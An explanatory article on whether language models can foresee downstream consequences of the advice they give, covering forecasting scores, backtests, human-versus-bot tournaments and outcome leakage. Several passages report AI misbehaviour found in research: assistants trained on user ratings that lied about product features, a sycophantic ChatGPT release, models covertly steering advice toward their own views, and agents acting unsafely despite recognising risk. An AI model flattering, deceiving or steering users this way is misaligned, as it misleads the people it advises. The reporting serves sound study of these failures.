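# Whether language models can foresee the consequences of the actions they recommend

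## What it means to foresee the consequences of an action

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. People ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, for advice on whether to take a job, how to handle an illness, or what a company or government should do next. Recommending an action implies a prediction that things will go better with it than without it. Whether they do often depends on effects that are delayed, indirect, or caused by other people's responses. Most of the concepts for testing whether a model foresees such effects predate language models and come from weather forecasting, statistics and sociology.

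In a hypothetical case, a city has 5,000 homes listed on short-term rental websites, and its council asks a language model how to slow the rise in rents. The model recommends that the city issue no more than 2,000 short-term rental licences.

### Direct effects and downstream consequences

The direct effect of the cap is fewer listings, which follows almost by definition if the city enforces the rule. The council cares mostly about what happens as a result. Some owners without a licence will turn to long-term tenants, which may ease rents. Visitors will compete for fewer rooms, which may push up hotel prices. These effects are indirect because the cap causes them through other changes. Other effects are reactions to the rule. An owner may keep letting without a licence, or offer only stays one day too long to count legally as "short-term". Some effects also take time to appear. After two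 years, the city's income from its tourist tax may have dropped because fewer visitors came, or risen because hotels charge more.

A downstream consequence is any effect that follows an action's immediate result, whether through other causes, after a delay or through people's reactions. These routes can overlap. Unlicensed lets are a reaction to the rental cap, for example, but enough of them would also undo its direct effect and any relief on rents. Shu (2026) argues in *Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* that an estimate of a policy's direct effect can be correct but incomplete, because the policy has changed the system in which later effects unfold. The mechanisms Shu lists include capture, where organised groups divert a policy to their own benefit, and burden shift, where burdens move onto people less able to bear them. The rental cap could produce both if letting companies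 bought up most of the licences and small owners struggled with the paperwork.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) defines indirect harm differently, as "negative consequences that are not immediately obvious". Its example is Medicare Part D, an American programme that was meant to make medicines affordable for older people but unexpectedly created barriers for those on low incomes. This definition captures why such effects matter, but it makes the category depend on the observer. A hotel owner, for instance, would see the effect on hotel prices at once. For a test, it is safer to define a consequence by its place in the chain of causes, which is the same for every reader.

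### Naming consequences, weighing them and acting on them

To foresee the consequences of an action, an adviser must at least be able to name what might happen, estimate how probable each outcome is, and change the advice when those outcomes justify it.

The first two are easy to confuse. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a proposal for AI tools that would help people plan, separates forecasting what will probably happen from scenario planning, which covers what might happen and what would lead to one outcome rather than another. A model that lists sixty effects of the rental cap will probably include most of the real ones, but the council cannot prepare for all sixty and learns little about which to expect. Another model might give an excellent probability for unlicensed letting when asked but never bring the subject up, so the person asking has to name that effect first.

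The method that names the most consequences is not always the best at choosing what to do. Shu compared several methods on 96 public-policy cases, each with a choice between implementing, modifying, piloting or blocking the policy. The method built to flag side effects had a recall (the share of real consequences that it named) of 0.975 and picked the expert's action in 87.5% of cases. A method based on feedback loops had a recall of only 0.785 but picked the expert's action in 94.8%. These methods were fixed sets of rules, so the figures don't measure any language model's performance, and no independent experts coded the cases.

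Language models show a similar split. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 decisions in cancer care. In 3% to 9% of the items, a model wrote the correct next step in its reasoning but did not give it as its answer. Although a next step in treatment is not quite a consequence, this is the relevant kind of failure because the model's recommendation did not follow from the correct consideration it had written down.

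*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in agents, which are models that operate software on a user's behalf. When asked whether an action was risky, the models said yes more than 98% of the time, but when told to carry out tasks in the same situations, they acted with complete safety in at most 25.6% of cases. The 98% figure somewhat overstates their ability to recognise risk, because every situation in the test was risky and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Most of the models also date from 2024, and newer work suggests that the gap is not inevitable. *GrandGuard* (2026), a test of chatbot safety for elderly users, found that many models gave unsafe answers to requests they recognised as risky when asked to classify them, but that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models did not show this pattern.

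The third ability might lag because an adviser has to think of the consequence unprompted and then weigh it against what the user seems to want. When a direct question names the risk, the model only has to judge it. A model can also foresee a consequence and be right to leave its advice unchanged. If the cap would raise hotel prices by 1%, for example, the council can reasonably go ahead. A fair test of the third ability needs a consequence that should change the recommendation, such as unlicensed letting on a scale that calls for a budget for inspectors.

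### Event, conditional and effect forecasts

The question "how likely is it that rents will fall?" can mean several things. Let Y stand for "the median rent on new leases is lower in two years than it is today", and A for "the council passes the cap".

An event forecast is a probability that Y will happen, with no action specified. Its symbol is P(Y). A conditional forecast is a probability that Y will happen in the cases where one observes A, written P(Y | A). An effect forecast is a prediction of how the outcome differs if the council carries out A rather than not:

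P(Y | do(A)) − P(Y | do(not A))

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that P(Y | do(A)) is the probability that Y would occur if someone imposed A on the whole population, which a randomized controlled experiment measures.

The three forecasts can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that P(Y) is 0.30 and P(Y | A) is 0.20, while P(Y | do(A)) is 0.35 and P(Y | do(not A)) is 0.25. The effect forecast is then +0.10, so the cap helps. But the conditional forecast is lower than the event forecast because councils tend to pass caps where rents are already rising fast, so news of a cap is a sign of a difficult market (statisticians call this confounding). An adviser who mistook the conditional forecast for the effect forecast would recommend against a cap that helps.

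More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. In Pearl's medical example, a doctor cannot learn whether curing a symptom would cure the disease from statistics on how symptoms and diseases occur together. The doctor also needs an assumption about what causes what, and observation alone cannot test that assumption. This matters for language models because much of what they read about cities and rental caps is a record of which places passed a cap and what happened next. They also read experiments and causal arguments, so they may well predict the effects of a cap better than that record alone would allow, but a good event forecast does not prove that they can.

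The kinds of forecast also differ in how easily anyone can check them. We can check an event forecast when the date arrives, but we can check a conditional forecast only if the council passes the cap. We can never fully check an effect forecast for a single city, because we can observe what happens there with the cap or without it, but not both.

### The Brier score and calibration

For forecasts that do resolve, the usual measure is the Brier score: the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For n forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes x,

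Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the model made three forecasts assuming the council would pass the cap, and the council then passed it.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings fall below 2,500 within a year | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hotel prices rise by more than 5% within a year | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
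| Tourist-tax income is lower two years on | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 0.86, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.29. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. The model did well on the direct effect and badly on the downstream ones. But the average depends heavily on the choice of questions. If we added nine questions as easy as the first, and the model forecast 0.9 for each and was correct every time, its score would improve to about 0.08, although it would be no better at foreseeing hotel prices or tax income.

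The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. In Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the worry was that forecasters would play the scoring system and report something other than what they believed. The squared difference discourages this. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecaster who reports p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. With a true probability of 0.3, honesty gives an expected score of 0.21, and rounding down to a confident zero gives 0.30. (Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2, and older figures are twice the modern ones.)

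Calibration is a narrower property. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model's probabilities can be taken at face value only if it is calibrated, but calibration is not enough to make them useful. If rents fell in 30 of 100 comparable cities, a model that gives every city a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast doesn't help any council work out whether its city is one of the 30. Brier made much the same point about rain, observing that forecasts near 0 or 100% are the most useful if they are right.

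### Why people fail to anticipate consequences

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the best-known account of failed foresight. It gives five reasons why people do not anticipate the consequences of their actions. These reasons apply to language models to different degrees.

Ignorance applies most directly to language models. A model's training text ends at some date, so the model will not have the city's current number of housing inspectors unless someone provides it or the model can search for it. Merton also meant that social causes often determine only a range of possible results, so even a well-informed adviser can give only a probability.

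Merton used "error" to mean mistakes in appraising a situation or choosing a course of action, especially assuming that what worked before will work again. Models seem prone to a similar error. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested them on policy findings from published research in economics and social science, and they failed systematically where the finding was counter-intuitive. A rental cap, for example, is usually expected to free up homes and lower rents. If owners in a particular city would sell to buyers of second homes instead, a model that relies on the usual expectation will miss that outcome.

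Merton's third reason, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the other consequences. Training can give a model a similar bias. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models to advise simulated shoppers. When the training rewarded the shopper's rating at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the shoppers saw how the purchase turned out before giving a rating, real value rose along with satisfaction. Another language model played the shoppers, so the study demonstrates a mechanism more than it measures real products. But a real product has had a similar problem. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 and explained in *Sycophancy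 in GPT‑4o* that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

The fourth reason is values, since people sometimes feel bound to act by a principle and do not look at where the action leads. The equivalent in a model is less clear. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes the closest candidate, in which language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. A model that leans toward rental caps might emphasise cheaper rents and pass over the lost tax income. That would be a biased selection of consequences, though, whereas Merton meant a refusal to consider them.

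The last reason is that a prediction can be self-defeating, changing behaviour so that it no longer comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes this problem precisely, and its reasoning applies to the rental cap. Suppose that widespread unlicensed letting always happens without inspectors and never happens with them, and that the council hires inspectors only if the model puts the chance of such letting above one half. If the model's forecast is above one half, say 80%, the true probability is zero. If it is one half or lower, say 20%, the true probability is one, so no forecast the model could give is correct.

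A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting each case separately: almost no unlicensed letting with inspectors, and a great deal without them. Both forecasts hold whatever the council decides, but only if forecasting affects the outcome solely through the decision about inspectors. If owners read in the newspaper that the city expects little enforcement and become more willing to let without a licence, the forecast also affects the outcome through them. Scoring is also difficult. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard rules such as the Brier score generally fail to reward correct forecasts in these settings, even when correct forecasts exist. A forecaster scored only on the future that comes about may gain by nudging the council toward whichever choice has the more predictable result. Of Merton's five reasons, the effect of a forecast on its own outcome may be the one that matters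 more for a widely used model than for any single human adviser, since the owners can ask the same model how to respond to the cap.

### What "reliably" would require

No adviser foresees everything, and some consequences are matters of chance. A model's foresight can be reliable without being complete, but reliability is still a demanding standard.

To foresee consequences, a model would have to be accurate across domains and delays. Mechanisms differ between fields, and Shu notes that financial rules tend to provoke arbitrage, while housing policy more often goes wrong through displacement and irreversible changes. Success at forecasting elections is therefore weak evidence for the council that a model can forecast rents. Accuracy over long delays is harder to test than accuracy over short ones because, as Forethought points out about scenarios, nobody can check one about 2030 until 2030.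 Tests will therefore tend to consist mostly of questions that resolve in weeks, while the tax income takes two years to appear.

The model would also have to be well calibrated within each domain and at each delay, not only overall. Overconfidence about effects two years away can offset underconfidence about effects two weeks away, so that the pooled record looks well calibrated.

Finally, the model would have to make few serious omissions, which average scores are least able to reveal. In the cancer-care test, Zhang and colleagues found that two models tuned for decisiveness, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven, without scoring higher overall. The Brier score can also miss omissions, because it covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Suppose the cap leads some owners to let out basements with no fire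 exit, and the model never mentions it. The omission doesn't affect the model's score, because there is no probability to evaluate. Even if the model does give a probability, the score barely distinguishes a 1% risk from a 5% one. In a year without a fire, the squared errors differ by only 0.0024.

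## Testing forecasts on events after the training cutoff

The council would have to wait two years to find out whether a model's forecast about rents was right. A backtest, also called pastcasting, avoids the wait by having the model forecast events that have already happened, using only what people knew before them. Investors have long tested trading rules this way on old prices. Nobody can test a human trader this way because, as FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out, a person cannot forget how the Brexit vote went and then say what they would have done before it.

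A language model cannot unlearn an outcome that was in its training data, but it can be tested on events after its training cutoff, the date after which that data contains little or no text. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting software, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cutoff was July 2025. Without web access, the model had no information about who won New York's mayoral election that November, so the election could serve as a forecasting question.

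### How a backtest works

The organisers first choose a past date that falls after the training cutoff of every model in the test but is long enough ago for the events to have resolved. FutureSearch considers going back a few months feasible, while events from a year ago or more would require an older generation of models that forecast much worse.

Next, the organisers write questions and set rules in advance for what counts as a yes. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The strike had to begin between those dates and last 168 hours without a break, and at least two reputable Nigerian news outlets had to confirm it. The rules had to be this precise because the union was already on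 strike on 15 October. Partway through its research, one model reached the answer yes, and only later corrected it because that strike had begun on 13 October, two days too early to count.

The hardest step is to freeze the documents that were available on the chosen date. Adding a date filter to an ordinary search engine does not prevent leakage, the entry of information about the outcome into the test, because publishers update old articles and search results can reflect later events. FutureSearch therefore saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about each question when it asks the question. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) instead uses a public archive of news pages and dates each article by when the archive's software saved it, because the articles' own publication dates were unreliable, with some as late as 2029.

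A frozen collection limits the model to what the organisers thought to save. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to avoid this by letting models search both an archive and the live web for material from before the chosen date. This makes the models' research more realistic, but the test then depends on the date restriction working on live pages.

The model then researches each question offline, as an agent that can search the collection and open pages. FutureSearch built its search tool to resemble Google. The tool runs a real search, discards every result that is not in the frozen collection, and writes new previews from the saved text. In the tests by Liptay and colleagues, an agent typically read 5 to 20 pages in full and took five or six minutes per question. It then gave a probability, which the organisers compared with the outcome using the Brier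 score.

The alternative is a live test, in which models forecast events that have not happened yet. The outcome cannot leak because nobody knows it. But live tests are slow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an American election, where finding out who was right could take years. Live tests also cannot be repeated, because by the time a new model comes out, the old questions have resolved and the web has changed. The new model therefore has to answer different questions from its predecessor.

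Researchers can rerun a backtest at any time, which makes small differences easier to detect and can show how much a model's answers vary by chance. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of the questions, some runs gave a probability above one half and others below. Two people who ask a model the same hard question may therefore get different answers.

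### Bench to the Future 2

Bench to the Future 2, a backtest by Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch, was released in April 2026. It has 1,417 questions that were first asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that December. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question. Nearly a quarter of the questions concern regulation and policy, and most of the rest cover American government, the economy, international security and court cases. These topics are closer to the council's problem than sports results would be.

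The researchers gave four leading models the same short prompt, with no advice on how to forecast. The table splits each Brier score into calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies, and refinement, which measures how well the model separated events that happened from events that did not.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
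|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Opus 4.6 was more accurate than each of the other models by a statistically significant margin. Grok answered only 1,300 of the questions because of technical failures. It was the best calibrated and the least accurate, because its probabilities matched how often events happened on average but varied too little from one question to the next.

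All four Brier scores are well below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. A stricter baseline is a forecaster who knows the overall share of yes answers and gives every question that probability. The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the refinement, plus a constant that depends only on that share. This forecaster would score the constant, about 0.20 for these questions, without doing any research. Opus 4.6 scored about a third lower, which shows real skill but leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

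Much of Opus 4.6's lead came from doing its own research. When all four models worked from the same ready-made research summaries and could not search, its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved ahead of it with 0.141. A council that asks a chat assistant for advice without letting it search should therefore expect worse forecasts than the headline scores suggest.

The researchers also built a stronger forecaster by combining several methods, such as averaging repeated runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting for past miscalibration. On the 1,367 questions that allowed a fair comparison, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus 4.6. Averaging the four agents' probabilities gave 0.125, about half of the improvement. The full gap of 0.011 is slightly more than the penalty for being 50 percentage points further from the truth on one question in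 25. The researchers acknowledge that they may have fitted their forecaster too closely to these questions, so its advantage could be smaller on new ones.

### Mistakes about threats and incentives

A reasonable forecast can still score badly, because an event correctly given a 20% chance happens one time in five. To separate bad judgment from bad luck, Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those that scored worst relative to the combined forecaster. The combined forecaster had no access to the outcomes either, so where it did well on a question, a better forecast was probably possible at the time.

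The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts high quality but found significant strategic errors in 24. Some were errors of forecasting technique, such as when the agent showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely but then gave too little weight to a milder version of it. The others came from the agent misjudging whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, or not understanding what those leaders stood to gain.

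The Nigerian strike is an example of the first kind of misjudgment. The Academic Staff Union of Universities had given the government a two-week ultimatum and then begun a two-week warning strike, with an indefinite strike to follow. Opus 4.6 put the chance of a new strike at 72%, and at 75% in a second run. Its main evidence was a warning from Chris Piwuna, the union's leader, that there would be "no going back" once the next stage of the strike began. But Piwuna had also said the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent found this qualification in its research but left it out of its final reasoning.

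The combined forecaster gave the strike only a 30% chance. Its stated reasons were that the two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that Nigerian universities close for Christmas. The union suspended its warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. On 23 December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise, and no qualifying strike took place.

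In the other case, the agent overlooked a motive. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house had scheduled the bill for a vote several times that year without voting on it, and Opus 4.6 gave it a 30% chance. The agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure but did not look into why the government might want the bill passed now. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and a new environmental law would look good. The combined forecaster took this into account and gave the bill a 70% chance, and the house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. Missing information was only part of the problem, since in a second run the agent found out about the summit and still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

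These errors concern the reactions that make downstream consequences hard to foresee. If a letting company threatened to leave the city over a cap on licences, the council would want to know whether the threat was serious. A model that takes a union leader's threat at face value might do the same with the company's. Still, the 24 errors came from forecasts selected for being bad, so they do not show how common the problem is. The experts did not review the successful forecasts, some of which may have been right for the wrong reasons. Most of the questions were also about politics, so mistakes about politicians were to be expected.

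### Results from newer models

FutureSearch has since released Bench to the Future 3, whose questions date from late April and May 2026, and ran the models on it between June and August. On the 2,015 yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's combined forecaster, which includes runs of Opus 5, scored 0.112.

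These scores can't be compared with those from the previous version because the questions are different. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 answered the same questions, so comparing them is fairer, and the result suggests that forecasting is still improving. But Opus 5 had training data up to May 2026, four months later than Opus 4.8. FutureSearch found no sign that this data revealed any outcomes, though it accepts that more recent background knowledge may have helped. FutureSearch also ran GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting and the Claude models at a very high one, so the ranking does not show which company's model is best at full effort.

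*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (October 2026) tested agents built on eight leading models, and its results seem less encouraging. On about a quarter of its 287 questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could look things up. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 75% to events that happen three times in four will be on the wrong side of 50% a quarter of the time. Still, the result means that a user who treats a model's "probably" as a yes will often be wrong.

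### Replaying prediction markets

Scores also vary widely by subject, which the average does not show. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed bets from Polymarket, a website where people trade on whether events will happen and the price works as the crowd's probability. For each market, they let the model read only Reddit posts written before a chosen moment when the outcome was still unknown. Their archive holds about 18 million posts and comments, and its monthly snapshots do not change after capture, so nobody can add later information to them.

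The design also lets researchers compare the models with the market price at the chosen moment. That price is a human forecast made from the same public information, so it is a much tougher standard than 50%. However, the results tables give the models' accuracy and Brier scores but no score for the market price, so the published results do not show whether any model matched the traders.

Ye and colleagues tested nine small, freely downloadable models on 216 markets, about half of which had resolved yes, with and without the archive of Reddit posts. Five of the nine scored worse than 0.25 without the archive. Eight improved when given it, and the best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. These models are far weaker than those in Bench to the Future 2, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The gains may also be larger than on an ordinary set of questions, because the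 researchers kept only markets that Reddit had covered well. The program that selected these markets had access to the outcomes and searched for posts supporting the winning side.

Reading the Reddit posts improved forecasts most on sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in concrete detail, but it made forecasts on entertainment considerably worse. Nearly all of the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would be number one in America that week, and the answer was nearly always no. A model with no access to Reddit stayed close to that base rate and was usually right. When it had access, it found excited posts from fans and treated them as evidence that the song would reach number one.

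*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) reports similar failures in larger models, including GPT-5, which are now a year or more old. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. A model that had correctly answered no switched to yes after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely. Another question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about the trucking show instead of the programme.

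Accuracy also depended on the subject. With no news to read, the four models in that study answered 84% to 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, but only 40% to 56% of the finance questions. Each subject had only 25 questions, and the geopolitics questions may have been easier if most asked about dramatic changes that rarely happen. Still, both studies give the council a reason for caution, because local news about a rental cap would be full of hopes from tenants' groups and warnings from owners, and a model could easily mistake the volume of either for evidence.

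### Live tests against people

Live tests can compare models with people, which backtests rarely do because people remember what happened. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) made this comparison using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Over three days, models and people predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

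Each forecaster worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out how much a project had raised so far. The models compared every project with every other one, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). The researchers ranked the projects by number of wins and compared this ranking with the ranking by money actually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

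Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.74, and put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The human benchmarks ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. One of three investors with business-school training had the highest human score and ordered 67% of pairs correctly. The 346 managers split the comparisons, and their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19, which is not reliably better than chance.

Gemini's lead over the managers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Since Gemini was the best of 19 models, some of its lead may be luck. The conditions also suited the models, because nobody could do research and GPT-5 had written the summaries. The result is good evidence that a model can pick winners from short descriptions better than a typical manager can, but weaker evidence that it can beat a professional investor who has time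 to do research.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a harder test by comparing bots with professional forecasters who have strong records. Bot makers enter bots that forecast upcoming events, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus scores the best ten bots, as a team, against the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

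| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring round, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better one. The professionals won on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did win. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference in the summer round was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.935).

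People do a little better in individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, and in summer four did. But bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, and FutureSearch lists a bot, laertes, as the overall leader. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

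The leading bots are more elaborate than what most people use when they ask for advice. The winner of the spring tournament ran several research services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which give a single model a news summary and a standard prompt. In spring, none of these reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. A chat assistant answering one question is closer to these simple bots than to the team that matched the professionals.

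ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Seventeen entries outperformed the superforecasters on questions generated from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. On questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

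The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It says that the estimate becomes less reliable over time and that it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human predictions they are compared with stay the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. The Metaculus results do not have this weakness, because the professionals and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and here too the two groups finish nearly level.

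Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well simply by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found that none, including the superforecasters, had beaten the price by more than chance could explain, while 442 had done worse than the price. The finding is therefore not specific to AI, but a high score on these questions may reflect the traders' foresight more than the system's.

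### Why good event forecasts leave advice untested

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast events over the next few weeks or months about as well as very good human forecasters. That makes it hard to argue that language models are incapable of foresight in general. But the council wants to know the effects of a rental cap, and these tests leave out much of what predicting them requires.

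Someone other than the model always writes the questions, so these tests cannot reveal which events the model would have failed to consider on its own. For example, a model asked to forecast a strike in Nigeria has already been given that possibility.

The delays are also far shorter than the two years the cap might take to affect the tourist tax. All the questions in Bench to the Future 2 resolved within about two and a half months, and those in Metaculus's spring round resolved within about five. In Hindcast, half the forecasts came 23 days or less before the market closed.

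More fundamentally, an event forecast does not specify an action, though this does not always matter. Someone deciding which of two Kickstarter projects to back with a small sum only needs to know which will do better, because the money will hardly change the result. But a founder who asks whether to lower the product's price needs to know what the change would do, and the Kickstarter tournament did not test that.

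Suppose that in October 2025 a Nigerian minister had asked two models whether to offer the lecturers more money, and both put the chance of a strike at 30%. The first model gives a 75% chance that the government makes a good offer, a 10% chance of a strike if it does and a 90% chance if it does not (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30). The second model puts the chance of a strike at 30% whatever the government offers. If we read these figures as the effects of the minister's choice, the first model should recommend making the offer and the second should recommend saving the money. Yet a backtest would give both models the same score, 0.09, because both forecast 30% and no strike took place.

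Asking more questions of the same kind would not reliably tell the two models apart. Asking for the chance of a strike given a good offer would help. The government did eventually agree to a large pay rise, so the first model's 10% would have scored better than the second's 30%. But nobody could score the 90%, because the government did not refuse. Bench to the Future 2 contains no conditional questions of this type. Liptay and colleagues suggest adding them in the next version and expect them to be significantly harder.

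## How knowledge of the outcome leaks into a backtest

A backtest measures foresight only if the model has no information about how the events turned out. This is hard to guarantee because outcomes can reach the model through its training text, the web pages it finds, and the questions themselves. Even small leaks matter when the leading models' scores are close.

### Outcomes in the training data

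The simplest kind of leakage occurs when a model's training data describes the outcome. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for American economic statistics by date, without giving it any data. For the months between January 1990 and the model's training cutoff in October 2023, its unemployment figures were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. For later months, the average error was 0.26 points. They also showed the model a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*. It named the exact date 47% of the time for headlines before the cutoff and 8% of the time for later ones. A correct "forecast" of the 2015 unemployment rate from this model would therefore be no evidence of foresight.

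Models recall some past data better than others, however. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled inflation and unemployment accurately but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. For most of the statistics they tested, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before its training cutoff, perhaps because books and papers about those months had not yet come out.

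A model may also have information about events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than OpenAI states. The model then gave the correct date for a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Companies also put recent facts into the standing instructions of their chat assistants. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

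### Later pages in search results

Models that search the web can find the outcome even if it was not in their training data. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens when a date filter is the only safeguard. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages dated before the question opened. A third of the roughly 39,000 pages retrieved contained information from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the answer, and for 41%, at least one stated it outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. A language model rated the pages, and its ratings matched those of human readers on 76% of a sample.

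Some of these pages had changed since publication. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the search returned a database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned an article from 2016 with a box of related stories, one of them about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which showed that there had been none by 2024.

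The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. When it read only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time. When it read the pages that gave strong evidence or the answer, its score was 0.108. The average effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the search would not always find the answer.

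Frozen collections like FutureSearch's solve the problem of later edits, but the order of search results can still leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, Google prominently displayed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. FutureSearch's tool also uses a present-day search engine to rank its saved pages.

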